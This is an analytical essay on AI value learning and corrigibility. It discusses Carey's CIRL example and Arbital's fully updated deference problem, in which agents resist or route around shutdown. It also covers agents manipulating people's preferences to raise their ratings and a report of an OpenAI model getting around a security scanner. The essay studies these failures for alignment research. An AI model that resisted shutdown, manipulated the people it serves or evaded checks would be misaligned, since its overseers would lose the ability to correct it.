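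The calculation also depends on what the agent believes before the study. If it thinks the chance of the bad outcome is 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent, it expects 9.79 from acting immediately and 8.99 from a perfect study, so it skips the study. It would skip the study for any probability below about 0.5 percent. The actual expected value of acting is still −11. An agent that is overconfident about a new state will also underestimate the value of research that could correct its overconfidence.

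Extreme pessimism can prevent research too. An agent that considers only the worst case will never do the study, because staying put guarantees 4, while even a perfect study leaves it with 3 if the new option turns out to be bad. Dearnaley's milder pessimism can avoid this. An agent that raised the probability of the bad outcome from 10 to 50 percent would still expect 6 from the study and do it, but one that raised it above 83 percent would not. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth argued more generally that AI agents might not value learning, and that even those that do might not learn people's actual preferences.

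### When complete data are not enough

The perfect study in the example reveals whether an option is good. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether an agent could learn what people want even with unlimited data. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, the agent has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any possible series of observations, and it must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open.

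An agent that predicts a person perfectly and does what she would do will repeat all her mistakes. To do better than she does, it has to decide which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. It can't do this just by predicting her more accurately, even though more accurate prediction makes a model better in most research. A theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann supports this. Christiano thought that if someone found a principled answer to what the human brain is optimizing, it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not the answer anyone is looking for. A simple model of error may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

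Suppose a woman keeps her flat at 17 degrees and says she likes it that way. She may enjoy cool air, or she may have grown used to saving money and would be happier at 21. An agent learning her values could offer her a free month at 21. If she then went back to 17, that might reflect a real preference or a strong habit. The agent could predict her behaviour correctly under either explanation, so it would never get a surprising result that might reveal that its model of her values was wrong.

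Dearnaley would have the agent use scientific knowledge about people, such as evolutionary psychology, as well as their behaviour and answers. This could help explain why a woman clings to a habit, but someone would still have to judge whether the habit is part of what she values. Christiano reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was more hopeful. Russell thought cognitive science might keep up with AI, so that the best available account of human error would always be good enough for the AI systems of the time. Christiano found this mostly plausible for a short period, or if AI systems did much of the cognitive science themselves.

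### Careful research on the wrong question

An agent can also do careful research without asking the important question. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI system whose makers have programmed it to optimize their preferences instead of its own. It announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. Such a system might survey people carefully about colour without asking whether they want the paperclips.

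Carey (2017) gives a numerical example of this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. An AI system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 or −50, with equal probability. Its operator knows the risky action's actual value and recommends an action. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action regardless of what the operator recommends.

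For the faulty system, research has no value at all. Both 2 and 54 are more than 1, so nothing it could learn about the operator's preferences would change its choice. The fault coincides with the bad outcome 5 percent of the time, which costs 2.5 on average. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the expected value is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

A shutdown button alone doesn't help, because the faulty system has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers make the system obey a shutdown command regardless of its beliefs, the operator can order the safe action and then a shutdown. This yields 1 if the system works and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the system can take a route where the button isn't available, the faulty version will do so.

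Carey pointed out that a wrong prior, the probabilities a system starts with before it sees any evidence, can do the same damage as a sign error. He preferred a safeguard that depends on one small, verified piece of software to one that depends on all the system's beliefs about values. An agent's own decision to do research is a safeguard that depends on all those beliefs.

### An agent that would rather finish its research

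Russell's group at Berkeley proposed that an agent uncertain about people's preferences should let them switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence that it is making a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded with the problem of fully updated deference, the objection that such an agent may stop deferring once it has learned enough, or even earlier if it expects to learn enough.

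Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI system that considers three utility functions equally likely. When the system starts to optimize the first, its programmers reach for the shutdown button. The system concludes that the first function is wrong and gives the other two a probability of one half each. Suppose the best compromise between them is worth 4, while people acting without the system would achieve 6 because they know which function is right. The system would then prefer shutting down to optimizing the compromise.

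But the agent can also avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then optimize that function itself. If it expects to achieve 9 this way, it will resist shutdown. Its incentive to learn about people's values, which Dearnaley relies on for safety, now gives it a reason to keep them from shutting it down. The example doesn't contradict Dearnaley, who argued only that the agent would do research before acting in new states, but it shows that an agent can be cautious about new states and still resist the people who want to correct it.

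According to Arbital, trying to make the system believe that further observation would teach it nothing fails because that belief would remove its reason to defer. The system defers only because it thinks people's actions depend on the right utility function, and if they do, it can learn the function by watching people.

A defender of Russell's approach replied that there is nothing wrong with this refusal if the true utility function is on the system's list and its beliefs are accurate, because people would then be better off if it continued. On this view the trouble comes from a bad list, which is a separate problem. Christiano answered that many researchers want a system that accepts correction because they doubt that anyone can write a good enough list. Both points seem right, but Christiano's matters more in states where people's values are hard to identify, because errors in the list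 are most likely there.

### Whether surprise would make the agent reconsider

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, doubted that repeated correction would make an AI system safe. (Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.) Defending his own position in the comments, Dearnaley thought it unreasonable to ask an agent to accept contradictory corrections forever, but argued that a good reasoner remains open to justified ones. If the sun failed to rise in the east a few times, people would soon change their minds about sunrise. Similarly, an agent that was almost sure of its model of human values should suspect that it had not considered the right hypothesis if it saw that people were frightened and wanted to shut it down for no reason it could explain.

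He suggested that the agent should look for new hypotheses after roughly 30 bits of contrary evidence, which means an observation its model gave a probability of about one in a billion, instead of accepting the coincidence. This improves on Carey's system, which can only choose among the possibilities its programmers gave it. It doesn't help when the wrong model predicts people's behaviour as well as the right one does, as with the woman in the cool flat, because no contrary evidence appears.

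Dearnaley also said that a good reasoner's next change of belief is as likely to be down as up. In fact, the expected change must average zero, but the two directions need not be equally likely. An agent that is 99 percent sure of something should expect a decisive test to confirm it 99 times out of 100 and refute it once. Such an agent is still open to correction, but it may see little reason to spend resources on the test.

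Gillen compared AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test a ship only on a lake, but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Tests on the lake reveal leaks that the builder can repair, but preparing for the storm requires a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The storm stands for the period after an AI system has done years of research, improved itself, and thought hard about its goals. Gillen argued that the system can't warn its developers about most of the flaws that would appear then, because it too would only be speculating.

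Dearnaley replied that a careful builder would take the ship out to sea for half an hour on a calm day, then return and study the instrument readings. He added that AI systems would do more of this work themselves as they became more capable. He guessed that the field was about a tenth of the way through the process and worried more about running out of time than about failing in principle. Gillen answered that getting from safe tests to unsafe conditions takes more theoretical understanding than anyone has now.

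Tests in mild conditions help predict how a system will behave in harsher ones if its behavior changes gradually with the conditions. Proofs of safe exploration make a similar assumption when they limit how fast value can change. It is less clear whether an agent's goals change gradually. Gillen expected that an agent which examined a habit and found it didn't endorse it would usually drop it at once. Another commenter pointed out that people often leave a religion in stages, and may suspect they will change their minds before they do. If AI systems also change in stages, developers would have some warning, provided the systems report their doubts.

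### Knowing a limit and respecting it

Even an agent with no wish to serve people has reasons to learn what they want, just as a fraudster has reasons to study his victims. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a question posted online, describes learning people's true utility function as the easy step because even a permanently misaligned agent would try to do it. Such an agent could know exactly where people's answers stop being reliable and use those states to get the answers it wants.

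Scientific skill therefore supports only part of Dearnaley's conclusion. It may allow an agent to locate the limits of its value model, but the agent stays within them only if it wants the outcome to be good for people. The long-running model at OpenAI that openly wrote about getting around a security scanner clearly recognized the restriction, but this did not stop it. Dearnaley includes wanting good outcomes for people in his definition of a value learner, so his argument holds for agents that meet the definition. Designers still have to produce that motive and check that it is there.

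Dearnaley replies that the motive doesn't have to be perfect at the start, because an agent that roughly cares about people will want to correct its remaining faults. But an agent that cares too little about people will also care too little about correcting that fault. Factual errors are easier to leave to the agent, because one that wants to please people but misunderstands what they like has good reason to find out.

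### Research that changes its subject

People may change their preferences when an agent questions them, gives them a trial or explains a plan, whereas a chemical's properties don't change because a chemist hopes for a certain result. Participants in deliberative polls changed their views even though the organizers tried to give them balanced information.

An agent may come to prefer research that has this effect. In the earlier example, a perfect study gives the agent an expected value of 8.4. Suppose that, for the same cost of 1, the agent could persuade people to rate the new option at 10 even if it turned out badly. If the agent counts only their later ratings, persuasion is worth 9, so it prefers that to the study. By the values people had beforehand, the result is −12.

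In *Motivated Value Selection*, Stuart Armstrong (2015) traced this problem to a difference between learning facts and learning values. An agent learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to acquire new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process. He reported that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but thought this might be too restrictive for agents in general.

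It helps to require that no action change, on average, the probability the agent assigns to each set of values. An honest survey meets this condition. If the agent is 90 percent sure that people will like the new option, the average of its possible beliefs after the survey is also 90 percent. Persuading people to like the option breaks the condition, because it moves the agent to 100 percent every time. The designer still has to specify which changes in people's answers are evidence about their earlier values and which are changes to those values. This boundary is unclear even between people. For example, a doctor who explains an operation to a nervous patient may be both revealing what the patient already wanted and changing it.

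*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* questions whether people would reach better values even with an obedient AI system to help them. Powerful people often choose advisers who agree with them, and many people have no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs. A system that accurately learned and respected these preferences could help preserve its users' mistakes. One commenter worried that the effects could build up over generations, as each generation grows up in a society that the AI system has partly built and then tells the system what to do next. Each step might look reasonable at the time, but the result could be a society that people today would rightly reject.

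The commenter suggested choosing between such paths by preferring the one that leaves people better able to survive without the system. This rule would exclude a future in which everyone lies still with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, but it wouldn't help choose between two healthy societies with different ideas of fairness. An agent could reduce the problem by recording what people want before it studies them, and by leaving some willing people out of each study to see what the study changed.

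### How well AI systems do research

Dearnaley's argument assumes an agent that can do research at least as well as skilled people. He recognized that an AI system might reach this level in mathematics and the natural sciences while still being poor at social science, and so become very powerful without understanding people. He replied that a value learner would see this as an urgent problem and use its skill in statistics and computer science to fix it. This reply again depends on the agent's motive, and on whether better statistics can fix the problem.

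Developers already give AI systems some research work. Claude wrote and revised the training data for Anthropic's experiments on teaching values, and OpenAI's long-running model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mathematicians can check a disproof line by line, and Anthropic could test the effect of its training data on its own models, but studies of people are harder to check. In the earlier example, a study that was right 80 percent of the time was worse than no study.

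Research on people can also be slow. A study of whether people still like a new way of living after ten years takes ten years, however good the researcher is. An agent could get an answer sooner by studying people who already live in a similar way, but if nobody does, it would have to wait or act on a prediction.
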